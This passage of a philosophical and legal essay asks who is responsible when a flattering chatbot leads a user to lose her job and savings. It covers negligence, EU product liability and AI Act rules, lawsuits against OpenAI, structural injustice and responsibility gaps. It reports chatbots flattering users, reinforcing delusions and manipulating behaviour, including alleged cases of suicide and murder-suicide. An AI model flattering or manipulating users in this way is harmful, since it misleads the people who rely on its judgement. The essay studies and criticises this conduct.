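
Suppose flattery leads one user in a million to lose £30,000. The expected loss is 3p per user, or £6 million across 200 million users. If the developer could prevent half of that loss by spending £500,000 on testing and retraining, it would be careless under Hand's test not to do so. Courts treat the formula as a guide at most, and a real developer would dispute every number in this example.

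The developer would also struggle to call the risk unforeseeable. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists financial harm among the damage people had already reported. It also suggests questions for companies, such as what they knew about sycophancy before a release, who approved the release, and whether they had compared how well flattering and candid versions retained users. Mara's lawyers would want the internal documents that answer these questions.

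Duty is harder to establish because Mara lost money without any injury to her body or property, which lawyers call pure economic loss. Courts are wary of compensating it, partly because one careless statement can cost many people money. The main English exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances, relied on the favourable answer and lost money. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

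This resembles the moral claim to honest advice, which also depends on an offer. A deployer might cite its terms of use, as the bank cited its disclaimer, but many countries limit how far a business can rely on such terms against consumers.

Mara must also prove that carelessness caused her loss, and a court's answer may differ from what seems fair. In the earlier example, the chatbot praised 10% of weak plans without the deployer's instruction and 40% with it, so it seemed fair to pay each flattered user three-quarters of her loss. A civil court normally asks only whether the carelessness more likely than not made the difference. The chance here is 75%, so all 40 flattered users out of every 100 with weak plans could recover their full loss. If the chatbot had praised 30% of weak plans without the instruction, the chance would be 25% and none of the 40 would recover anything, even though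 the instruction misled about ten of them. Mara would have to prove separately that a candid review would have kept her in her job.

### The chatbot as a defective product

Product liability does not depend on carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) makes a manufacturer pay for certain damage if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. It covers products that enter the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification arrives in a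 software update, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could later come under the new rules.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and whether or not she pays for it. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that sells the system under its own name. Mara could therefore claim against both companies, and each could be liable in full for any damage the directive covers.

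However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the deployer might argue that it doesn't cover the word "excellent", just as it doesn't cover bad advice in an e-book. Mara could reply that her complaint is about software that produces flattery when it runs, and the directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Her reply seems stronger, but the courts will have to decide.

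A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect, so a chatbot isn't defective merely because it judges plans poorly. Courts must consider how the company presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. A company can't make a defective product safe just by listing its side effects. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

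A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence fits the version of Mara's case in which science did not yet know about flattery, but it would fail in 2026. A developer that supplies a model as a component also has a defence if the defect lies in the deployer's design of the finished product, and that design might include the deployer's instruction to be supportive.

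The directive limits which kinds of damage people can claim for. If the chatbot was defective and caused all of Mara's losses, her position would be as follows.

| Mara's loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Salary she gave up by resigning | No, because it is pure economic loss |
| Savings she spent on the business | No, for the same reason |
| Distress that is not a medical condition | Not by itself |
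| Medically recognised damage to her psychological health | Yes |
| Earnings she loses because that condition stops her working | Yes |

So she would recover nothing under the directive in the original case. A user would have a much better claim if a chatbot had reinforced his delusions until he needed psychiatric treatment.

### Misleading consumers

Consumer law often starts with what a business said about its product. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead consumers in ways likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken, such as buying or keeping a product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which draw on this older law, explain that authorities need not prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, only that it could. Even accurate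 information can mislead if the trader presents it badly. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and careful, but the EU's Court of Justice accepts that cognitive biases may affect her.

Suppose Mara's deployer advertised "candid feedback on your business plan", and the chatbot calls 90% of weak plans excellent. The advertisement is misleading even if everyone in marketing believed it. It could easily persuade someone to subscribe, so Mara has a good case over her subscription. But her largest loss came from resigning, which was a decision about her job rather than the chatbot, so this law fits that loss badly. The law would also help her less if the deployer had made no claims about the chatbot's judgement.

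### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if "the objective, or the effect" is to substantially change someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

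The word "effect" means that nobody need have aimed to distort behaviour, but "purposefully" seems to require intent. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "purposefully" to cover techniques that objectively aim to steer people, even if no human intended them. One of its examples is a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation can earn high scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that can also reward flattery. The Commission also lists deceptive techniques separately from "purposefully manipulative" ones, and says that false information can count as deceptive because of its effect alone. A court might interpret the bans more narrowly, because the guidelines don't bind judges and the Commission itself says the bans should be read narrowly.

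A developer might try to use two exceptions in the guidelines. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. A model that incidentally makes things up may also fall outside it, particularly if the provider warned users, built in safeguards and kept the model out of sensitive areas such as health. Flattery is hard to call "incidental", since it errs consistently in one direction and training can reinforce it. But a developer that had tested for flattery and trained against it would have a reasonable defence.

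In the Commission's closest example, a wellbeing chatbot encourages people to exercise hard without rest or water. If it is foreseeable that some users will follow this advice and have heart attacks, and the provider does nothing to prevent this, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. On this reading, the ban works rather like negligence, because much depends on what the provider could foresee and what it did in response.

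Significant harm can be financial. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether its effects accumulate, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort generally fall below the threshold, and a week of misplaced confidence surely does too. Losing a job and one's savings could well be above it.

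A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mara can complain to the authority, but the fine would not compensate her, and she would need another law for that. The authority could also find that the company did wrong without finding that it wronged her, which would make its decision monadic in Michael Thompson's terms.

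### Lawsuits against OpenAI

American courts are now receiving many claims about agreeable chatbots, most of them over deaths or mental illness. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT was a defective product, that it gave their son instructions for suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers. OpenAI denies causing his death. It blames his misuse of the product and cites terms that forbid users to seek advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer answers that Adam used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

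According to Orlins's advocacy newsletter, *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, while OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The first figure would help show that the company could foresee the danger, and the second that it took some care. Both figures come from parties to the case, and the press does not appear to have reported a verdict or a ruling on which side is right.

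Validation is more central to the suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, because the harms to him and to her raise different questions. The ruling was procedural, and the judge made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

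American courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a question the EU has settled in its legal definition of a product. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts agree, defective-product claims will fail no matter how sycophantic the model was, though negligence claims might survive.

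Plaintiffs often combine claims that need intent with claims that don't. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two on behalf of users who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists negligence and product liability among the claims, along with deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. A jury that doubted anyone at OpenAI acted deliberately could still find the company negligent.

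The plaintiff most like Mara is a Florida pastor who relied on a chatbot's advice about his own decision. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he alleges ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Unlike Mara, he has a physical injury to claim for.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

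Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose civil penalties, award damages, restrict work on self-improving AI, and make OpenAI give up profits from young users who came to harm. No court has established the allegations. OpenAI could have intended ChatGPT to be agreeable without intending it to agree with delusions. A claim that the company misdescribed the product's safety can succeed without proof that it intended ChatGPT to agree with delusions.

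### What a judgment can show

A court can make a company pay without deciding that it did anything morally wrong. The directive on defective products describes liability without fault as a way of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. A manufacturer can insure itself and add the cost to its prices, while an injured user may be unable to absorb the loss. This is a good reason to make the manufacturer pay even if it took every precaution.

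The directive also lets member states remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Suppose the same undiscoverable defect causes the same illness in two users in different countries, and only one country has removed the defence. The developer is liable only in that country, even though it did the same thing for both users.

A finding of negligence is closer to a moral judgement, but the law can still hold people to a standard they couldn't meet. English courts expect a learner driver to drive as well as a competent one, so a learner who crashes while trying her hardest may be liable without deserving much blame.

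Penalties can depend even less on what the victim suffered. If a company earns £1 million from flattery and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed £4 million to make the flattery unprofitable on average. That figure depends on the company's earnings and its chance of getting caught, so it would be the same whether Mara lost her savings or wasted an afternoon.

She could also lose in court and still have been wronged. The directive excludes pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, leaving them to other laws, yet a company that discriminates against someone plainly wrongs that person. Claims under the directive also expire, usually three years after the injured person knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. If she missed that deadline, she would lose her legal claim, but this would not change how the company had treated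 her.

A lawsuit can still help answer the moral question by revealing facts. Under the directive, someone with a plausible claim can make a company disclose relevant evidence, which might include the tests it ran and the warnings its staff gave. This evidence could show whether Mara's developer was careless or merely unlucky. But if a court dismisses her case at the start because she lost only money, the company may never have to disclose it.

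## Whether there can be a wrong with no wrongdoer

Suppose the companies disclose their records and Mara's lawyers find no evidence of carelessness. She may still feel wronged, though she can't name anyone who wronged her. Whether such an "agentless wrong" can exist depends a good deal on what "agentless" means.

### Four meanings of "agentless"

A wrong that nobody intended can still have a wrongdoer. When a hiker was injured in the quarry that Ali carelessly left unfenced, nobody intended the injury, but Ali was clearly the wrongdoer. So the fact that nobody intended the flattery of Mara doesn't show that it had no wrongdoer.

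Someone may instead mean that nobody is culpable. Suppose Mara tells Daniel in confidence that she wants to resign. A new medicine makes him delirious, and he tells her boss. He has a complete excuse, but he still broke her confidence, and he will probably want to apologise when he recovers. The philosopher Jake Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, accepts that someone can be a wrongdoer without being culpable. Feinberg seems not to. *Does Victimless Damage Exist?* (Cabezas 2020) quotes his view that one person wrongs another by "indefensible (unjustifiable and inexcusable) conduct" that violates a right. On this definition, Daniel did not wrong Mara, because he has an excuse. But then she hasn't suffered a wrong, so the case is not one of a wrong without a wrongdoer.

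The culprit may also be unknown. If a driver hits a parked car and speeds off, the driver is still at fault even if Mara, the car's owner, never learns who it was. Likewise, if one of two companies must have cancelled a test for flattery and neither kept records, one of them is at fault even if nobody can tell which.

Finally, a person may suffer a loss when no agent has acted at all. A gust of wind blows a scrap of newspaper onto Mara's desk. The only legible word on it is "excellent", and she takes this as a sign that she should resign. Her loss is agentless in the strict sense. A chatbot's flattery is different because, even if the chatbot isn't an agent, people trained it, released it and invited the public to ask it questions.

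In a harder case, many people act, none of them wrongly, but their combined actions leave someone in a position that seems to wrong her. Nobody committed this supposed wrong, so it is agentless, as in the case of the gust of wind. Anyone defending agentless wrongs needs a case of this kind.

### The case against agentless wrongs

To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to them. One can therefore argue that a wrong with no wrongdoer is incoherent, because nobody would have failed in a duty.

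1. A person has suffered a wrong only if someone failed to do what they owed her.
2. Only an agent can owe anyone anything.
3. In a strictly agentless case, no agent failed to do what they owed her.

It follows that nobody is wronged in such a case, just as nobody is wronged by an earthquake. But as Diberardino and colleagues point out, a harm may need a remedy even if it isn't a wrong. A cancer-screening algorithm that follows the best clinical evidence will still give some patients false results, and those patients need help even though nobody has wronged them.

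The premise that only agents can owe things is hard to deny, and it doesn't exclude companies or states, which may be agents as groups. The premise that every wrong involves somebody's failure is easier to challenge because it is close to a definition, and a critic might object that defining agentless wrongs away doesn't refute them. But the definition isn't arbitrary, because apology, redress and forgiveness all require somebody other than the person wronged. If nobody should have acted differently and nobody has anything to apologise for, it is hard to see what Mara would add by calling her loss a wrong rather than a misfortune.

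Apparent cases of a wrong with no wrongdoer often still involve an agent. Cabezas mainly discusses the reverse problem, damage without a victim, such as the publication of a dead person's love letters, but she allows in passing that there may be moral damage for which no agent is responsible. However, she defines moral damage as the result of a moral agent's action, so somebody must have acted in these cases, even if that person isn't responsible for the result.

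In a draft paper, the philosopher David Estlund (2020) poses what he calls the culprit problem, asking, "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" He quotes a document that refers to the "grave sin of injustice" in the present state of the world, and wonders how systems and situations could sin. A drought is bad for a town, but nobody thinks it is wrong. In a later version of the paper, which the blog post *Structural Injustice, and the Piacular* quotes, Estlund asks how a social structure could be "not only bad but also wrong" when no individual has acted wrongly.

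### Sandy's search for a home

The best-known example comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Sandy, a single mother of two, has to move out because a property developer has bought her building and plans to convert it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses. An agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help her, but she can't afford anything near her work, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat, but the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She no longer has the money, and she now faces homelessness.

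Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice. Sandy has done nothing to deserve her situation, which is a predictable result of how property markets, planning and finance normally work, rather than bad luck like being struck by lightning. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) stresses that everyone Sandy dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently. But she lives in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that put her at risk, and nobody there should have such insecure housing.

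Young gives two reasons for not blaming anyone for the general shortage of housing. The first is that nobody can trace a particular part of the shortage to a particular person. Well-paid professionals who move back into the city encourage investors to convert old buildings, but no one can say that any given buyer caused Sandy's landlord to sell. The second is that these people act within accepted norms. The landlord could have refused to sell, but nobody expects landlords to do that.

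Difficulty in tracing causes doesn't show that there is no wrongdoer. If a thousand people each tip a little poison into a river, nobody can say whose poison killed which fish, but all thousand acted wrongly. The point about norms is more relevant, since people who follow accepted norms may have done nothing wrong. But accepted norms can be bad, and Young herself thinks structural injustice should make people question what they normally accept. Perhaps landlords ought to do more for their tenants than anyone now expects. If so, Sandy's landlord acted wrongly, though he may have a good excuse.

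In *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, Robin Zheng calls the ways people unwittingly take part in widespread injustice through everyday actions "structural wrongs", and these wrongs have many agents. Zheng distinguishes summative criticism, which passes a final judgement on how someone did, from formative criticism, which only tries to help them do better. On this approach, one could suggest, without condemning a buyer, that he think about whom a conversion displaces. *Iris Marion Young, Responsibility for Justice*, a review of Young's later book, credits her with drawing attention to hardships that are not easily traceable to intentional wrongdoing by individuals. That wording also leaves room for wrongdoing that is careless or hard to trace.

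Young is more concerned with explaining who should do something about Sandy's situation than with showing that Sandy has suffered a wrong. She contrasts liability, which falls on whoever caused a past harm and usually clears everyone else, with what she calls political responsibility. This is forward-looking, and everyone who takes part in the process shares it, including its victims. How much each person should do depends on their connection to the injustice, their power to change it, the privileges they get from it and their interest in ending it. Young still thinks that banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame, but blaming them doesn't release everyone else from political responsibility.

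### Starting from the complaint

One could also defend agentless wrongs by starting with the person who suffers. If Mara is entitled to complain, she has suffered a wrong, whether or not anyone can find a culprit.

The political philosopher Judith Shklar comes close to describing a wrong with no wrongdoer. According to De Gruyter's *Injustice in the Era of Covid-19*, Shklar thought that the line between misfortune and injustice moves as societies develop. A disaster that was a misfortune a hundred years ago can be an injustice today if people could have prevented it, or could respond properly and don't. She called an injustice passive when it results from complacency, unpreparedness or neglect.

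This is a useful correction to the habit of ignoring victims until they can name a culprit. But the line moves because of what somebody could have done. If a city could have strengthened its buildings and didn't bother, earthquake survivors have a complaint against the city. They may not know which office ignored the problem, but their complaint is about neglect, and only agents can neglect anything. Likewise, Nicolas Cornell's case of the overheard lie still involves a liar. Mara's sense of grievance is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that there is something to find. Shklar accepted that people who feel they have suffered an injustice are sometimes mistaken.

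### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, would deny that Sandy's situation is even unjust. He holds that only human conduct can be just or unjust. People can call a state of affairs just or unjust only if they hold someone responsible for bringing it about or allowing it. Calling a birth defect unjust, for example, makes sense only if one means to blame a creator.

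In a market, each person's position depends on the choices of a vast number of strangers, and nobody intends or foresees how well a particular person will do. Hayek compares this to a game. Players can cheat, but if everyone plays by the rules, the result is neither just nor unjust. He grants that the distribution a market produces would often be very unjust if somebody had chosen it deliberately. Since nobody did, he argues, a person who does badly has no just complaint against any individual or any group acting together. He thinks people who complain of social injustice are treating society as though it were a person.

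Hayek is right that Sandy can't complain to "society" as she could to a landlord who cheated her. But he allows that a situation can be unjust if someone is responsible for *allowing* it. Young thinks housing shortages are predictable where there is no large-scale non-profit investment in housing, and a government could provide some. Hayek would answer that a government powerful enough to settle everybody's position would destroy their freedom. That objection is serious against planning a whole economy, but much weaker against building some housing.

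According to *Is Social Justice a Mirage?*, a thorough critique of social justice must also deal with the claim that injustice results when the rules predictably favour some players. If a board game starts every player with red pieces ten squares behind, a red player who loses can reasonably object to the rules, even if nobody cheated.

In any case, Hayek's objection does little to defend Mara's developer, because he says that organisations' actions can be just or unjust, and a company that designs, trains and sells a chatbot is an organisation. At most, his argument applies to the wider market, where flattering chatbots may take customers from candid ones without anyone having planned it.

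### A wrong to Mara, or a condition she lives under

Suppose flattering chatbots outcompete candid ones because users prefer them and investors follow the users. People who can pay an accountant would still hear the truth about their plans, while people who can't would be left with a product that tends to please them. If this became widespread and those who could change it did nothing, Young's account would give good grounds for calling it unjust.

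It still wouldn't be a wrong to Mara in particular. Her neighbour lives under the same conditions and has the same objection to them, although he has never shown a chatbot a business plan. It is also unclear who would apologise to Mara. Millions of users helped produce the situation by choosing the answers they enjoyed, and it would be odd for each of them to ask her forgiveness. She has more reason than most people to want the situation changed, but others share her complaint.

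A defender of Young might say that Sandy's fellow citizens together owe her access to decent housing and have failed to provide it. That failure would wrong Sandy, but it would have a wrongdoer, most plausibly the state. If the citizens have no organisation that could act for them, each may instead have a responsibility to help create one. Young thinks people have considerable discretion over how they meet such responsibilities, which makes it hard for Sandy to show that any one of them has failed her.

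Chatbots also fit the idea of structural injustice less well than housing does. Thousands of buyers, lenders and officials shape a city's housing, whereas a single developer decides how to train its model and when to release it. Young accepts that a corporation can count as one agent when people assign liability. Treating flattery as a shared responsibility too early would benefit a developer that had failed to test its model.

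### When the developer was careful

The hardest case for Mara is one where the companies did everything anyone could reasonably ask. Suppose her developer tests its model on thousands of business plans and trains it against flattery until it overpraises only 2% of weak ones. If users submit 50,000 weak plans a year, about 1,000 will still receive false praise. The developer could halve that number by making the model harsher, but the model would then wrongly discourage 10% of good plans, up from 5%. With 15,000 good plans a year, the change would spare 500 people false praise and wrongly discourage another 750. The developer reasonably decides to stop at 2%.

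It also tells users that the model sometimes overrates their work, and it corrects faults within days of learning about them. The deployer is equally careful. Mara reads the warning and takes it seriously. But the chatbot calls her plan excellent and gives detailed reasons that convince both her and a sensible friend. She resigns and loses her savings.

If a wrong requires fault, nobody wronged her. The developer knew that its model would flatter some users, but knowing this doesn't make the developer negligent. A hospital that offers a good vaccine knows that a few patients will react badly, but it doesn't wrong them if it chose the vaccine carefully and told them about the risk.

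Someone who believes in strict duties can reach a different verdict, but only if a company owed Mara a candid review no matter how careful the company was. If Frick is right, the companies couldn't defend themselves just by showing that releasing the model was permissible. But Mara would still need a right to a candid review, and the warning suggests that the companies offered a careful review, not an infallible one. If the deployer had guaranteed that every review would be candid, it would have broken its word to her, like the driver who promised her neighbour a lift and got stuck in traffic.

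On a structural view, we look at the circumstances in which Mara sought advice. If most developers were this careful, people who couldn't afford an accountant would have a cheap adviser that was usually right about weak plans. That doesn't look unjust, even though the adviser would fail some of them badly. If this developer was losing customers to companies that flattered them, there might be an injustice in the market, but it wouldn't explain what went wrong in Mara's conversation.

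| View | Did anyone wrong Mara? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | No | She may need help, but nobody owes her redress for a wrong |
| Strict duty | Only if a company guaranteed a candid review | That company owes her redress, though it does not deserve blame |
| Structural | No, though she may live under unjust conditions | Companies, users and governments should change any unjust conditions |

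None of these views implies that Mara was wronged without a wrongdoer. If the deployer broke a guarantee, the deployer is the wrongdoer. If there was no guarantee, the fault-based verdict seems correct because Mara can't point to anything that either company should have done differently for her, though the verdict is hard on her. It may still be troubling that nobody deserves blame for such a large loss, but that is a separate question.

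### What a faultless harm calls for

The careful developer may still have something to do for Mara. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver regrets having killed the child, whereas a bystander can regret only that the child died. Williams called the driver's regret agent-regret. It differs from guilt, which is appropriate only when someone has done wrong. Wojtowicz points out that people also feel agent-regret about minor accidents, such as spilling a stranger's pint.

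Wojtowicz discusses a woman whom the journalist Alice Gregory calls Patricia. The sun blinded Patricia as she was driving, and she killed a motorcyclist. She became impatient with friends who told her it was "just an accident", and she wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her away. Wojtowicz assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault. He suggests that she wanted punishment because it would at least recognise that she had done something. Her friends meant to comfort her, but they spoke as though the death had merely happened to her.

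Jordan MacKenzie and David Sussman suggest that a faultless driver might accept being treated much like a wrongdoer. The parents would then have someone to be angry with, and perhaps later to forgive, which may be easier for them than facing blind chance. Wojtowicz thinks this asks too much. To be forgiven, the driver would have to repent of driving perfectly well, and the parents might come to believe that he really was careless or malicious. Treating him this way would also put him in the same position as a driver who had been drinking and hadn't bothered to put on his glasses.

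Wojtowicz would prefer the person who caused the harm to explain what happened, perhaps apologise without admitting to any wrong, and try to make amends in a way that suits the loss. If you break someone's fishing rod by accident, you can mend it, or take them hiking if they only wanted a day outdoors. He also considers adapting restorative justice meetings between offenders and victims, so that both people can understand the harm without blaming anyone. He offers these ideas as a starting point and doesn't claim that every victim has a right to them. If Mara did have a right to an explanation, a company would wrong her by refusing to give one, even though the flattery itself had wronged nobody.

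A company that tells Mara only that AI can make mistakes is saying something like "It was just an accident." This is true, but it ignores the company's part in producing the reply. A careful developer could instead tell her what it has found out, and the deployer could give her the list of flaws she should have received. They could also help cover her loss. If ten users a year each lose £30,000 this way, covering their losses would cost £300,000, or 15p for each of two million subscribers. That low cost is a good reason to set up a fund, and either company could pay from it without admitting to a fault it didn't have.

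Companies probably don't feel agent-regret, though some of their engineers may. A company can still acknowledge what it did and act accordingly. But a careless company that would like to call the result an accident can also say "We deeply regret what happened." Mara can't tell from the wording which kind of company she is dealing with, so she should ask what it tested and when before she accepts the statement.

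## Whether responsibility gaps exist

When a careful company's product causes a loss, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Many philosophers find this troubling when the product is a machine that seems to act on its own, because they think somebody ought to be responsible for what it does. They call this a responsibility gap. If such gaps exist, responsibility may be missing in Mara's case even if nobody wronged her.

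### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, coined the term for machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker can't foresee.
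3. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has better information than the person watching, or would cost too much to watch.
5. There is therefore a growing class of outcomes for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that people won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

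The premise about learning fits Mara's chatbot less well than it fits the lift, since the developer can usually test the same model that Mara will use. The premise about prediction is true of particular replies, since nobody could have known that this chatbot would call this plan excellent. But a developer can predict how often its model will overpraise weak plans. Matthias dismisses such predictions in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't go wrong.

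That is true, but people often have to answer for a risk even when they can't predict the particular harm. The man who left a spill on the stairs at Grand Central couldn't have said who would slip, but whoever slipped still had a complaint against him. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It is the main point for Mara, because even though the companies hadn't predicted the chatbot's exact words, she can complain that they offered it to her.

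### A robot that commits a war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that somebody should be responsible, because the same act by a human pilot would be a war crime. He considers three candidates.

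The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. An autonomous machine can also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as she does when she orders long-range artillery to fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison eventually fails, because an aircraft that really chooses its own targets makes decisions that the officer doesn't control. He also thinks the aircraft can't be responsible, because we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and we can't punish a thing that can't suffer.

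Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do. He holds that a just war requires somebody who can be responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing people without meeting this condition treats them "like vermin", and concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

This is a good reason to keep such aircraft out of war, but it doesn't apply easily to Mara's chatbot. Sparrow's gap arises when a machine departs from what its makers encouraged. The developer of Mara's chatbot encouraged answers that people approve of, and the chatbot gave Mara such an answer. That makes the developer more like the artillery officer than like the parent of a grown-up child. If Semler is right that current models don't act for reasons, they are also less autonomous than the machines Sparrow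 has in mind. Sparrow says that when something with little or no autonomy causes harm, any responsibility belongs to whoever put it in a position to do so.

### What counts as a gap

Outcomes for which nobody is responsible are common. When a flood ruins Mara's shop, nobody need be responsible, and there is no gap. A definition therefore needs two conditions. There is a responsibility gap of a given kind for an outcome if and only if

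1. nobody meets the conditions for bearing that kind of responsibility for it, and
2. somebody should bear that kind of responsibility for it.

The kinds of responsibility that matter here are blame, answerability (having to explain what happened and why) and repair. A gap in blame would require that nobody meets the conditions for blame but somebody should be to blame anyway. It is hard to see how both could be true, since blaming someone who doesn't meet the conditions would be a mistake. People do say "Somebody must be to blame for this," but usually they expect an inquiry to find a culprit, or they are expressing how terrible the outcome is. Neither makes anyone blameworthy, so a gap in blame seems impossible.

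But "should" still makes sense when nobody has the job in question. Suppose a child drowns in a hotel pool that has no lifeguard. No lifeguard failed to watch her, but there should have been one. Similarly, an orphan should have a guardian even if nobody has a guardian's duties until a court appoints someone or a relative volunteers.

People can assign or take on answerability and repair, as they can guardianship. A company can appoint someone to investigate complaints about a product she had no part in making. Gaps in answerability and repair are therefore possible, and an army creates one if it sends out Sparrow's aircraft without deciding who will answer for it. Sparrow also wants somebody to punish, and the army can't meet that demand by appointing someone, because an appointment doesn't make a person guilty.

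### Denying the gap, or denying that it matters

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, in the sense of missing blame. Some harms that machines cause are blameless, they say, so no blame is missing. When someone is to blame, it is designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators, who are indirectly responsible.

A critic could reply that indirect blame may be too small for the harm. An engineer who skips a test has done something fairly minor, but 200 users may lose their livelihoods because of it. This is partly answered by the fact that skipping a test that protects 200 million people is worse than skipping one that protects ten. A large loss also doesn't make anyone more careless. Ursula, who drove drunk and ran over a child, was no more at fault than Lara, who drove drunk and got home safely. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp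 seem to be right about blame, but their argument doesn't show that somebody will always be there to explain the harm or repair it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. He opposes both the pessimists who would halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it. A natural reply is that a gap could exist without technology being its source. The hotel pool case involved no computer, and a company's committees can lose track of who is responsible without one.

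Köhler, Roughley and Sauer likewise hold that AI leaves our ordinary ways of assigning responsibility basically intact. Mara's case supports them, since the old ideas of offers, carelessness and broken promises seem to cover most of it. But she still needs facts to apply those ideas. Whether a manager cancelled a test is an ordinary question that Mara can't answer if the company keeps its records private. She may then feel that nobody is responsible when she just can't find out who is.

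According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots generate responsibility gaps but denies that these have to be a problem. Champagne thinks this makes as little sense as speaking of calamities that don't bother anyone. On the definition above, Champagne is right about the word "gap", because something is wrong if somebody should be responsible and nobody is. But Königs could keep his point by calling the situation an absence of responsibility instead.

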